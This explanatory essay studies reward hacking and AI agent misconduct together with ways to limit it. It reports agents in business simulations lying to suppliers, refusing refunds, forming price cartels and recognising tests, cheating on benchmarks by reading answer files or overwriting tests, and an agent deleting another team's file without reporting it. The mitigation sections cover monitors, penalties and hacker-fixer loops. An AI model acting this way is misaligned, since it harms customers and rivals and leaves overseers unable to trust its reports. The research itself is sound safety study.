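Because the program's choice can depend on last week's prices, it can find a rule such as "charge €4 if both cafés charged the same price last week, and €3 otherwise". When both cafés follow this rule, they charge €4. A café that undercuts once earns €1,300 that week. The following week both charge €3 and earn €600 each, and then both return to €4. Over the two weeks, undercutting is worth 1,300 + 600δ, compared with 1,000 + 1,000δ for staying at €4, where δ is the weight the program gives next week relative to this week. Undercutting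 is worth more only if δ is below 0.75.

Neither program needs any concept of an agreement. Each has eight numbers, and the numbers happen to make price cuts unprofitable for the other.

### Whether this happens in real markets

*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* points out that programs can't learn to collude while they are still choosing prices at random. In the example, against a rival that picks either price half the time, charging €3 earns €950 on average and charging €4 earns only €600, and the rival never punishes undercutting. So the programs first learn to charge €3. High prices can emerge only later, as random choices become rarer and each program starts to face a rival whose behaviour depends on its own.

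Learning this way takes a long time. With 15 possible prices for each of two firms and a memory of one period, there are 225 situations and 3,375 estimates, and the program has to update each estimate many times. Calvano and colleagues' programs needed about a million steps. Prices in the German retail petrol market change about once an hour, and *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* says a million steps would take dozens of years at that rate. (At exactly one change an hour, they would take 114 years.) Calvano and colleagues acknowledged the problem. A company could train its program in a simulation first, but real rivals might not punish price cuts in the same way as the simulated ones.

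The petrol market also provides the best evidence that something similar does happen. Researchers studying the spread of pricing algorithms among German stations found that margins rose gradually after stations adopted them, as if the software were learning. If the stations' programs did learn to keep prices up, they can't have taken a million hourly steps to do it, so they must have used a faster method than Calvano and colleagues' programs did.

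*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that most collusion experiments use Q-learning, and only in particular models of competition. Nobody has shown that real sellers commonly use it. Simpler software may be enough to raise prices. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) reports that Brown and MacKay showed in 2023 that simple pricing rules can do this in competitive markets without explicit coordination.

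Researchers also disagree about why prices stay high in the experiments. The programs may be punishing price cuts, which *Learning to Charge More* calls genuine collusion, or they may have stopped looking for profitable cuts, which it calls spurious collusion. Abada and Lambin argued in 2023 that the high prices of Q-learning programs come from imperfect exploration rather than sophistication. In the two-café example, both programs would have tried €3 in an unlucky week, rated it too low and never tried it again. *Learning to Charge More* gives conditions under which prices can get stuck this way once experimentation ends, and a minimum probability that they do.

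Whether collusion is genuine or spurious matters to anyone who wants to bring the price down, though some economists care only about the price itself, because customers pay €4 either way. More experimentation would probably undo spurious collusion, because a program would eventually find that €3 earns €1,300, but it would not undo genuine collusion, because a program that tried €3 would earn €1,300 and then be punished. In Calvano and colleagues' test, a price cut led to retaliation and then a return to high prices, which suggests that at least some of the collusion in their experiment was genuine.

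### Sales pitches tuned on simulated customers

Prices are easy to compare, but a seller can also earn more through what it tells customers. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tuned two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write better sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon. The procedure had four steps:

1. The model reads a product description, reasons about it and writes a pitch, then does this again for a second pitch.
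2. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, plays 20 customers with different personalities. Each one comments on the two pitches and picks one.
3. The pitch that most customers prefer becomes a training example, together with the reasoning that led to it. The other pitch goes in the bin.
4. Training makes the model more likely to produce reasoning and pitches like the winners.

This selection is very light, since it makes a single pass and keeps the better of two pitches for each of 1,024 products. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments, which could show which parts of a pitch had worked. The prompts included instructions to stay truthful.

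El and Zou then compared each trained model with its original on 1,024 other products. A third model, GPT-4o, checked the pitches for misrepresentation, meaning claims that went beyond or contradicted the product description. Human evaluators checked GPT-4o's accuracy. The paper's summary reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the full results show that these two numbers come from different training methods.

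| Model and training method | Share of comparisons won against the original | Pitches with misrepresentation | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, winning pitches only | 56.3% | 2.28% → 2.41% | +5.7% |
| Llama, with text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Qwen, winning pitches only | 50.1% | 0.91% → 1.43% | +57.1% |
| Qwen, with text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% | +39.6% |

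The "6.3% increase in sales" means that Llama's share of wins was 6.3 percentage points above one half when it trained only on winning pitches. Misrepresentation rose by 5.7% in that version, and the 14.0% rise came from the version trained with text feedback. The summary's figures for simulated elections also combine different runs, with a 4.9% gain in votes from Llama and a 22.3% rise in disinformation from Qwen.

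The absolute numbers are small. If each of the 1,024 test products got one pitch, Llama's increase from 2.28% to 2.60% means about 27 misleading pitches instead of about 23. El and Zou ran GPT-4o's check three times and got stable results, which shows that the check is consistent, but the increase still might not appear with another 1,024 products.

The sales results also give little sign that more deception leads to more sales. Qwen's misrepresentation rose the most in relative terms, while its sales hardly changed. El and Zou report a strong positive correlation between performance and misaligned behaviour in 8 of 10 cases, but each correlation seems to use just three data points, the original model and its two trained versions.

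Their social media experiment gives clearer evidence. The models wrote posts about news articles, and simulated users picked the ones they preferred. After training with text feedback, Qwen won 57.5% of comparisons against its original version. The share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49, which is unlikely to be due to chance. But the same training reduced Llama's disinformation rate from 7.78% to 5.53%, while Llama also won slightly more often than before. Across all the tasks, harmful behaviour increased in 18 of the 20 combinations of model, training method and type of harm, so the direction is fairly consistent even though several of the individual increases are weak.

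Real people also preferred the tuned pitches. They picked Llama's text-feedback version over the original in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. The figure for simulated customers was 55.9%, so they were a good guide to what persuades people. The comparison doesn't show whether false claims made the pitches more persuasive. GPT-4o judged about 27 pitches in a thousand misleading, so most of the improvement must have come from pitches it considered honest.

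### Trying things out and planning ahead

The café's software, the pricing programs and El and Zou's models all improved by trying behaviours and keeping or reinforcing those that earned more. A planning agent can predict that a strategy will be profitable before anyone has tried it, which makes a big difference in price fixing.

| | Hill-climbing | Q-learning | Planning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
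| What it acts on | Whether the last change raised profit | The estimated value of each price in each situation | Instructions, messages, notes and general knowledge |
| How it could get to €4 | Both cafés happen to raise prices in the same week, and neither tests a cut afterwards | A very large number of rounds | An email to the other café |
| Effect of a written rule against price fixing | None | None | It may obey the rule, ignore it or look for a way around it |

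A planning agent can therefore use strategies that trial and error would struggle to reach. For example, it can make a false claim about a rival supplier's prices, which works only if the claim is complete and believable. It can also accept a loss now for a gain later, for instance by selling stock cheaply to a competitor until the competitor depends on it.

However, a planner can also reject a profitable change, which the café's software cannot do. A language model, for example, may refuse to fix prices because it has learned that price fixing is illegal. But a planner acts on its beliefs about the score, which may be wrong, while trial and error measures the real effect of each change, if only for a week.

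Planning and local search aren't fully separate, because developers use local search to train the language models that do the planning. A model may reason its way to a false quote because similar behaviour earned rewards during training. But once it is running a shop, it can come up with the false quote without trying random emails.

### A year with a vending machine

The most detailed evidence on planning agents with a profit goal comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by having them run businesses. It introduced its vending-machine simulation in *Vending-Bench* (2025) to test whether language models could do a simple job over a long period. Each task in the simulation was easy, but the models often got worse as the months went by.

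Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, which lasts one simulated year. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine's location. If it misses the fee for more than ten days in a row, the run ends early. The agent searches the internet for suppliers, orders by email, stocks the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some suppliers overcharge or try to swap the goods, others go out of business, and customers write to demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

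Andon Labs tells the agent in the prompt that only its final bank balance will count. Readers of the results pointed out that the prompt also instructed models to "do whatever it takes" to maximise that balance.

In the solo version, one agent runs one machine. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other, trade and cooperate, but each gets its own score. Price cartels can occur only in the arena, and an agent's balance there also depends on which models it plays against.

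#### Invented quotes

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) covers models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning showed it had made the number up on purpose.

In one solo run, Claude Opus 5.5 asked its supplier to lower the price of a soda from $1.35 to $1.00, and the supplier refused. It then told a competing supplier that its current one charged $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices. It also claimed to have bought from that distributor for months, when it had been about three weeks.

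Grok 4.7 asked a wholesaler to lower its price from $2.55 to $2.45. Soon afterwards, it wrote to a different supplier as if the wholesaler already charged the lower price. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model Andon Labs had caught lying to suppliers. It also kept goods it had never paid for and continued selling stock it had promised to withdraw.

#### Refunds that never arrived

Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, ended its solo year with about $8,017. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes a customer who asked for a refund on an expired Snickers bar. The model agreed, then reasoned that "every dollar matters" and did not pay. According to the website Claude World, the model listed avoiding refunds among its successful strategies in its end-of-year review and put the savings at hundreds of dollars. Grok 4.7 refused most refunds, and Opus 5.5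 refused them too.

Refusing refunds is a simple example of what can happen when a score leaves something out. Paying a refund immediately lowers the balance, and the only possible benefit to the balance is that the customer may come back.

#### Cartels

Opus 4.6 also agreed with a competitor in the arena to charge three dollars for bottled water. When a ChatGPT model's machine sold out of Kit Kats, Opus 4.6 raised its own Kit Kat price by 75%. The price rise is ordinary business, but the water agreement would be illegal in most countries.

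Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports on five arena runs with Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 started all the price collusion, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to join, and GPT-5.5 never did. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which partly explains the difference, but its emails were also more than twice as likely to be about coordination.

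Fable 5 wrote in its reasoning that price fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered proposing a pricing agreement to a competitor and noted that this could pass as "market stabilization". The pricing programs in Calvano and colleagues' experiment could neither recognize collusion as wrong nor describe it as something else.

Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part, but it still lied to suppliers.

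### What the models earned

All the balances below are averages of five or six simulated years from solo runs. The last column also includes behavior from the arena where noted.

| Model | Solo balance | Conduct that Andon Labs reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Cartels in all six arena games |
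| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Deceptive and power-seeking |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, rejected collusion in the arena |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Lied to suppliers, withheld refunds, fixed prices in the arena |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Cited real prices, never joined a cartel in the arena |

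When GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 competed in four arena games, they averaged $10,530, $8,094 and $7,930 respectively. GPT-6 Sol won three of the games. Each model earned less than it had alone, by 27%, 12% and 25% respectively, presumably because rival machines took some customers and pushed prices down.

Small gaps in the solo results may not mean much. Andon Labs gives Opus 5's average a margin of about $2,100 either way, so its $245 lead over Opus 4.7 could easily be luck. The balance also leaves out the cost of running the agent. A simulated year cost $810 in fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting those fees would narrow the gap between the two models from about $1,090 to $380.

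### Whether the agents only did as they were told

Many readers of these results object that the agents were just following instructions. The agents were told that only the balance counted, and no real customer lost money. Players also deceive each other in poker and the board game Diplomacy, and a model that refused to bluff would be bad at both.

If this objection is right, Vending-Bench contains no gaming. The bank balance would be the true objective, because the people who set the task said so, and using a false quote to lower the price of soda would just be good play. It is strongest for the haggling, since suppliers in the simulation also use dishonest tactics.

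But the prompt can't be the whole explanation, because models given the same goal behaved very differently, and each had limits on what it would do to reach it. GPT-6 Astra had the highest balance and never lied. Opus 5.5 turned down collusion about thirty times, although the prompt did not forbid it. Fable 5 lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to.

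Andon Labs tentatively suggests that Fable 5's limits depended on how easily someone might detect the conduct rather than how much harm it would do. Soft deception and quiet price agreements are harder to detect than fraud. One model's behaviour in one set of simulations is weak evidence for this, as Andon Labs warns.

#### Did the dishonesty pay?

GPT-6 Astra earned the most without lying, but lying may still have helped the models that did it, since Astra may simply be a better planner. The results of two older models are consistent with bad conduct increasing earnings. On their own, Opus 4.7, which was deceptive, earned $10,937, and GPT-5.5, which quoted real prices, earned $7,524. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) likewise reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models and earned less.

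How much a lie helps probably depends on what it is about. Andon Labs found that the best-performing models work steadily through the year and are good at getting low prices, either by negotiating hard or by finding better suppliers. False quotes were meant to lower prices. The one about the $1.00 soda cut the cost by 26%, and Claude World reports that Opus 4.6 got a 40% reduction by falsely telling a supplier that it ordered exclusively from them. But a model can also get a low price by asking more suppliers, which takes longer and involves no deception.

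Refusing refunds looks much less valuable. Opus 4.6 reported that it saved hundreds of dollars this way. Even $400 would be only 5% of the final balance, much less than the gap between most of the models in the table. An owner who cared at all about customers would have lost more than they gained, as the café's owners did in the later hours of soliciting reviews.

The evidence on cartels is less clear. Fable 5 started every cartel in its five arena runs and still finished behind Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. This doesn't prove that collusion fails, because a cartel's founder can do badly even if prices rise, when a rival undercuts it. In the two-café example, a café that charges €3 while its rival charges €4 earns €1,300. GPT-5.5 stayed out of every cartel and could have benefited from other machines' high prices, but Andon Labs' finishing order doesn't show whether it did.

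A better test would run the same model many times with the same prompt, but add a sentence requiring honesty in half of the runs. The difference in balances between the two halves would be how much money honesty costs that model. Comparing models from different companies can't isolate this cost because the models also differ in other ways.

#### Agents that recognise the test

Fable 5 also reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". A model that believes this may treat real customers better, so its refusals to give refunds are weak evidence of what it would do in a real shop. They are still some evidence, because a model could mistake real customers for simulated ones.

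Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Andon Labs' vending-machine simulation as a test, but this didn't help it make money. It came 12th, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The model recalled from the benchmark's paper that each product had a built-in reference price and a fixed sensitivity to price changes. It suspected a set-up when a supplier went bankrupt and a test question when customers complained. It was partly right, since Andon Labs deliberately includes dishonest suppliers and sudden bankruptcies in the simulation.

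Fable 5.2's suspicion may have cost it money. It placed only small orders, so it missed out on wholesale prices, and it bargained weakly. The café's software could not make this mistake, because it does not model where its score comes from. If bulk orders raised the week's profit, it would keep ordering in bulk.

### Profit over 77 hours

In December 2026, Andon Labs published results from a benchmark that used real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses with $1,000 per business and no human help. The rules banned cold outreach and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours, which ruled out some tactics that had worked in the simulation.

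All 15 businesses in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first by average profit, with a loss of $89 per business and no sales. It spent only $65 per business on advertising. One business sold same-day funeral programmes, made two sales and lost $503. Another, called Santa Picked Up, made four sales and lost $177.

A business that spent nothing would have beaten all of them, because profit was measured over 77 hours. Advertising costs money immediately but may take weeks to bring in customers. Hill-climbing on the café's weekly profit would have the same bias and would probably cut the advertising budget to zero.

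## Ways to limit gaming and what they cost

In the café that solicited reviews, each hour of asking added eight points to the review score, on top of any change caused by the hour's effect on customers. Owners who knew this could have set the software to reject any extra hour that raised the score by less than eight points in total. It would then have stopped at two hours instead of six, with a review score 16 points lower and a customer benefit 16 points higher.

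Real owners rarely know the bias that precisely. Most remedies for gaming depend on an estimate of how wrong the score is, and a bad estimate makes them wasteful or useless.

### Stopping early

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) worked out a stopping rule of this kind in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. Like Skalse and colleagues, they represent each policy as a point, and the possible policies fill a shape with flat sides. A reward function is a direction, and a policy earns more the further it lies in that direction. The larger the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's, the more the two disagree.

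A two-dimensional example shows why true reward first rises and then falls. Suppose an hour of cooking costs a café €20, an hour of cleaning costs €10, and the budget is €120 a day. The true value is the total hours of cooking and cleaning, but the score counts only cooking, so the directions in which the two increase fastest are 45 degrees apart.

| | Cooking (hours) | Cleaning (hours) | Cost | Score | True value |
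|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | €80 | 2 | 6 |
| Budget runs out | 4 | 4 | €120 | 4 | 8 |
| Partway along the limit | 5 | 2 | €120 | 5 | 7 |
| End | 6 | 0 | €120 | 6 | 6 |

While there is money left, the software can add cooking without cutting cleaning, and both columns rise. After that, it can only move along the budget limit, where each added hour of cooking replaces two hours of cleaning. Karwowski and colleagues show that the same happens with more dimensions. If the angle is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises until the search hits a side of the shape and has to turn. Each turn makes the climb less steep and a fall in true reward more likely.

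To see how often this happens, they ran simulations in grids, branching trees and randomly generated worlds. Each proxy blended the true reward with a random second reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. People don't design proxies by mixing in random rewards, so the figure is weak evidence of how often real metrics fail.

The stopping rule needs an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The search stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its steepest possible gain. In the café, the gain is 1 per unit at first. It drops to 0.45 along the budget limit, because two more hours of cooking require a move of about 4.5 units. With θ set at 45 degrees, sin θ is 0.71, so the search stops when the budget runs out, at a true value of 8.

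If θ is right, the rule always stops the search before any true reward within that angle starts to fall. It prevented every fall in the experiments, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses reward because it guards against the worst case. For example, if an hour of cooking were really worth three hours of cleaning, continuing to the end would raise the café's true value from 16 to 18, but the rule would still stop the search early.

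Setting θ too small is worse. Owners who believed the angle was at most 20 degrees would lower the threshold to 0.34, and the search would continue until the café did no cleaning. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from a limited number of expensive evaluations, such as expert judgements. In large environments, even working out where a policy lies in the shape can be slow and imprecise.

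### Staying close to known behaviour

Another option is to let the search continue but charge it for unfamiliar behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues, who define a proxy by its correlation with the true reward under a base policy, prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)).

Here r is that correlation, and both gains are measured from the base policy in standard deviations. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. If the right-hand side is positive, the true reward must have risen.

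Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and a café starts always doing something that ordinary cafés do 10% of the time. Then χ² is 1/0.1 − 1 = 9, and the score has to rise by more than 1.8 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees an improvement. The required rise is 60 standard deviations if ordinary cafés do it one time in 10,000, and no rise is enough if they never do it. The method therefore maximises the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ², and the penalty can be smaller when the correlation is stronger.

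Developers of language models already use a penalty of this type, usually based on KL divergence. In the café example, KL divergence rises fourfold, from 2.3 for the one-in-ten behaviour to 9.2 for the one-in-10,000 behaviour, while √χ² rises 33-fold. A large reward can therefore outweigh a KL penalty more easily than a √χ² penalty.

Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend penalising a policy for reaching different situations from the base policy, as well as for taking different actions. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at any moment, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. The table shows the true reward in four of their five tests, where higher (less negative) is better.

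| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run |

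(For a chatbot that gives a single reply, penalising actions and penalising situations amount to the same thing.)

Without a penalty, every policy did much worse than the base policy it started from. With the χ² penalty, the traffic and glucose control policies got about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward. The pandemic policy got only 11%, and about a fifth with the best penalty tried. Presumably, good pandemic policies are very different from the base policy, so the penalty ruled them out along with the bad ones.

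These results also use the best penalty strength for each method, and finding it required the true reward. Someone who didn't know the true reward would have to guess the strength, although the χ² penalties on situations seemed to work over a wider range. Penalizing departures from existing behavior also preserves its faults. If most cafés already pester their customers, a café that stays close to what they do will pester people too. The penalty can also discourage good strategies because they are unusual, as a penalty for straying from human play would have done with AlphaGo's move 37.

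### Choosing at random from the top

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a weaker form of optimisation called quantilization, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer starts with a distribution of ordinary actions, for instance weighted by how likely a person is to take them. It ranks the actions by expected score and picks at random from, say, the top 10% instead of taking the best.

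The five settings with the highest review scores on the café's ten-setting dial score 90, 60, 55, 50 and 50. Picking one of these five at random gives an expected true value of 44, compared with 5 for always picking the highest-scoring setting.

| Settings kept | Expected review score | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 90 | 5 |
| Top 2 | 75 | 32.5 |
| Top 3 | 68 | 40 |
| Top 5 | 61 | 44 |
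| Top 6 | 58 | 44.2 |
| All 10 | 49.5 | 41 |

The quantilizer does protect against gaming, but its score of 44 is only three points better than choosing a dial setting at random. A single hill-climb averages 49 because the valley usually keeps it from reaching the locked payment screen. The quantilizer would still offer protection if there were no valley.

A quantilizer that chooses from the top tenth of actions makes any action at most ten times as likely as it was in the original distribution, so the expected cost is at most ten times as high. For the top 1%, it is at most 100 times as high. Best-of-ten has the same tenfold limit, since ten draws can't make any action more than ten times as likely to appear. Taylor showed that quantilizers are optimal among strategies that limit expected cost in this way.

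Ten times a small risk can still be too much, and the size of that risk depends on the original distribution. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Repetition also weakens the guarantee, because choosing from the top half ten times in a row can make a particular sequence of actions up to 1,024 times as likely as under the original distribution.

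### Measuring more than the score

The first three remedies accept a flawed score and limit how hard the search pushes it. Owners can also collect more information.

The café could adopt a guardrail metric, as Bing did with sessions per user, and keep a change only if revenue rises and the share of regulars who come back does not fall. This would catch many strategies that make money by annoying people, but it can miss small harms. If the café's tests can't detect a fall of 1%, twenty accepted changes that each lose 1% of regulars will together lose 18%. Comparing the current settings with last year's, as well as last week's, would reveal the drop.

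Adding guardrails catches more harm but also blocks more good ideas. With 20 independent guardrails, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless change has a 64% chance of setting off at least one. Laidlaw and colleagues object more fundamentally that constraints move the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing the right constraints and weights.

A held-out measure is one that the search does not use. *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a 2017 collection of small test environments, gave an agent a visible reward and kept a hidden score for what the designers wanted. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapted these environments for language models. Even without training on the tasks, the leading models scored well on the visible reward but fell short on the hidden safety objectives. Reinforcement learning did not correct this. Some behaviour that looked safe came from misunderstanding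 the task, so a good hidden score can also be misleading.

Held-out measures lose their value when people act on them too often. If the owners pick the best of a hundred versions of the café by its held-out score, the optimizer's curse applies to that score too. They can keep the measure useful by consulting it rarely, but then it gives the search less guidance.

Judging changes by delayed outcomes slows testing. A café that judges each change by how many customers return three months later can test four changes a year, instead of about fifty with a weekly score. It could use the weekly score to choose changes for a quarter, then undo them all if fewer customers return. That would be faster, but it would discard good changes along with bad ones.

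Finally, someone can inspect the strategy itself. An owner who opened the café's settings would notice within seconds that the payment screen was locked. Inspecting an AI agent's work takes far longer, and the result depends on who reads it and how. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 1,518 runs of 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and found that, under ordinary instructions, 37.1% of passes involved cheating. Some models looked up published solutions, and others read answer files from the test system. Excluding the cheated passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. An earlier study of the Cybench benchmark found cheating in only 3.4% of successful runs. The two studies may have covered different models, so more careful reading may not explain the whole gap.

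Government testers caution for this reason that their counts of cheating may be too low. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the cheating rates found by its automated monitor as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, had people check every case of successful cheating it reported, but warns that its review tool may have missed others.

### Why patches move the search elsewhere

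Owners usually block an exploit once they find it. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) gives an example from KernelBench, which times AI-written kernels with a standard Python clock function. An agent can replace that function with one that always returns zero, so that any kernel appears infinitely fast. Moving the clock into a separate process that the agent can't modify prevents this.

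Blocking one exploit may lead the search to another, because it keeps whichever remaining option scores highest. Suppose a café has three equally harmful tricks that score 90, 80 and 70, while the best honest setting scores 60. With enough restarts, the software moves to the second trick when the owners block the first, and then to the third. Customers gain nothing until the owners block the third trick, and by then the owners may have concluded that repairs don't work. Even a large enough penalty can leave the software stuck at the old setting, as happened with the locked payment screen.

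Kouremetis saw a similar shift with written instructions. One prompt told the models to solve each task legitimately and not to search the internet for the answer. The strictest version listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, a large drop for a few sentences of text. But the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test system, and four models cheated more under the strictest prompt. The chatbot trained on simulated users' ratings had made a similar switch when a filter targeted its lies about bookings.

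Developers can look for the next exploit before the search does. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) automates this in a loop:

1. A "hacker" model reads the scoring code, which it can't edit, and tries to earn the target reward without doing the task.
2. A judge model decides whether a high score came from an exploit or from honest work.
3. A "fixer" repairs the scoring system, and the loop accepts the repair only after validating it.
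4. The hacker attacks the repaired version.

The loop ends when its budget runs out, and may end earlier if the hacker uses up its attempts without success. Such a failure is good evidence that this hacker can't find an exploit, but a stronger model still might. The validation step matters because an overly strict repair can reject honest solutions.

### Correcting the model during training

Developers can also discourage exploits while a model is learning. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) trains a monitor on data from other domains, then penalises or discards the training examples that the monitor flags. Its standard for success is that hacking should fall while performance on the real task keeps improving. This is sensible because a model could avoid hacking by learning nothing.

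*Countdown-Code* compared four interventions by a similar standard. All four held hacking below 20%, but only two preserved legitimate performance. One was a flat penalty for each detected hack. The other, removing all hacks from the examples the model imitated before reinforcement learning, kept hacking near zero throughout. Penalties also helped on tasks outside training. As the penalty increased, one model's hacking rate fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on a set of LeetCode problems. All four methods need some access to the true reward or to whether an answer is a hack, information that developers often lack.

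A monitor used in training also becomes part of what the search optimises, so training can favour hacks that the monitor misses. Similarly, Ofria's digital organisms evolved to stop copying themselves during tests but continue at other times.

Some researchers use the model's internal activity to weaken the training signal from hacks. *From Rebound to Remedy* tested models on LeetCode problems where they could overwrite the tests, and one small model ended up hacking 99.9% of the time and legitimately solving only 1.2% of problems. In two Qwen3 models, the paper's remedy substantially cut hacking and restored coding performance, with no measurable downside where there was no loophole. Scaling down the signal worked better than subtracting a fixed amount because it acted mainly on the hacks with the highest rewards.

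In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) add or remove a pattern in a model's internal activity that is associated with hacking. They report much less hacking without a comparable loss of ability. Patterns extracted from coding tasks also reduced hacking in other domains.

Learned reward models need continual correction because training keeps exposing new flaws in them. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes one method, tested on models trained for clinical counselling and creative writing. When the reward model was used alone, its score kept rising, but results on outside benchmarks eventually fell. The method has a language model periodically read the answers produced in training and write penalties for bad habits that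 the reward model seems to encourage. A judge then applies these penalties. With them, training kept improving the models for longer. The drawbacks are that the judge must evaluate every training answer and that the method can only penalise habits the language model recognises as bad.

These remedies treat one model at a time. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see one another's submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, as did 34% of those that saw a cheat an AI reviewer had rejected. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen no submissions. Rejecting a cheat is therefore weak protection if other agents can still read it, and deleting it from the shared record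 seems wiser.

### How much current models cheat

In December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety of AI models, published cheating rates for 20 models that can be compared across models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

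| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small gaps in the table may be luck, since Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. But luck can't plausibly explain the gap between 62.8% and 0.8%. The models faced the same scenarios, so the gap shows that capable agents don't inevitably cheat often when a task has loopholes, and that how developers build them makes a very large difference.

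The table can't show why some models cheat less than others. The models differ in size, training data, rewards and probably much else, and even two models from one company can be far apart, as Google's are. Opus 5.5 cheated less often than Opus 5, but that could be because Anthropic fixed its training tasks, penalised hacks or changed something unrelated. Finding out would require training two copies of one model identically except for a single remedy. *Countdown-Code* made this kind of comparison, but with small models.

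A low rate also may not carry over to other kinds of task. Opus 5.5 lied to suppliers in Andon Labs' vending-machine simulation, where the instructions and incentives were different. Models that recognise they are being tested may also behave better than they would in real use.

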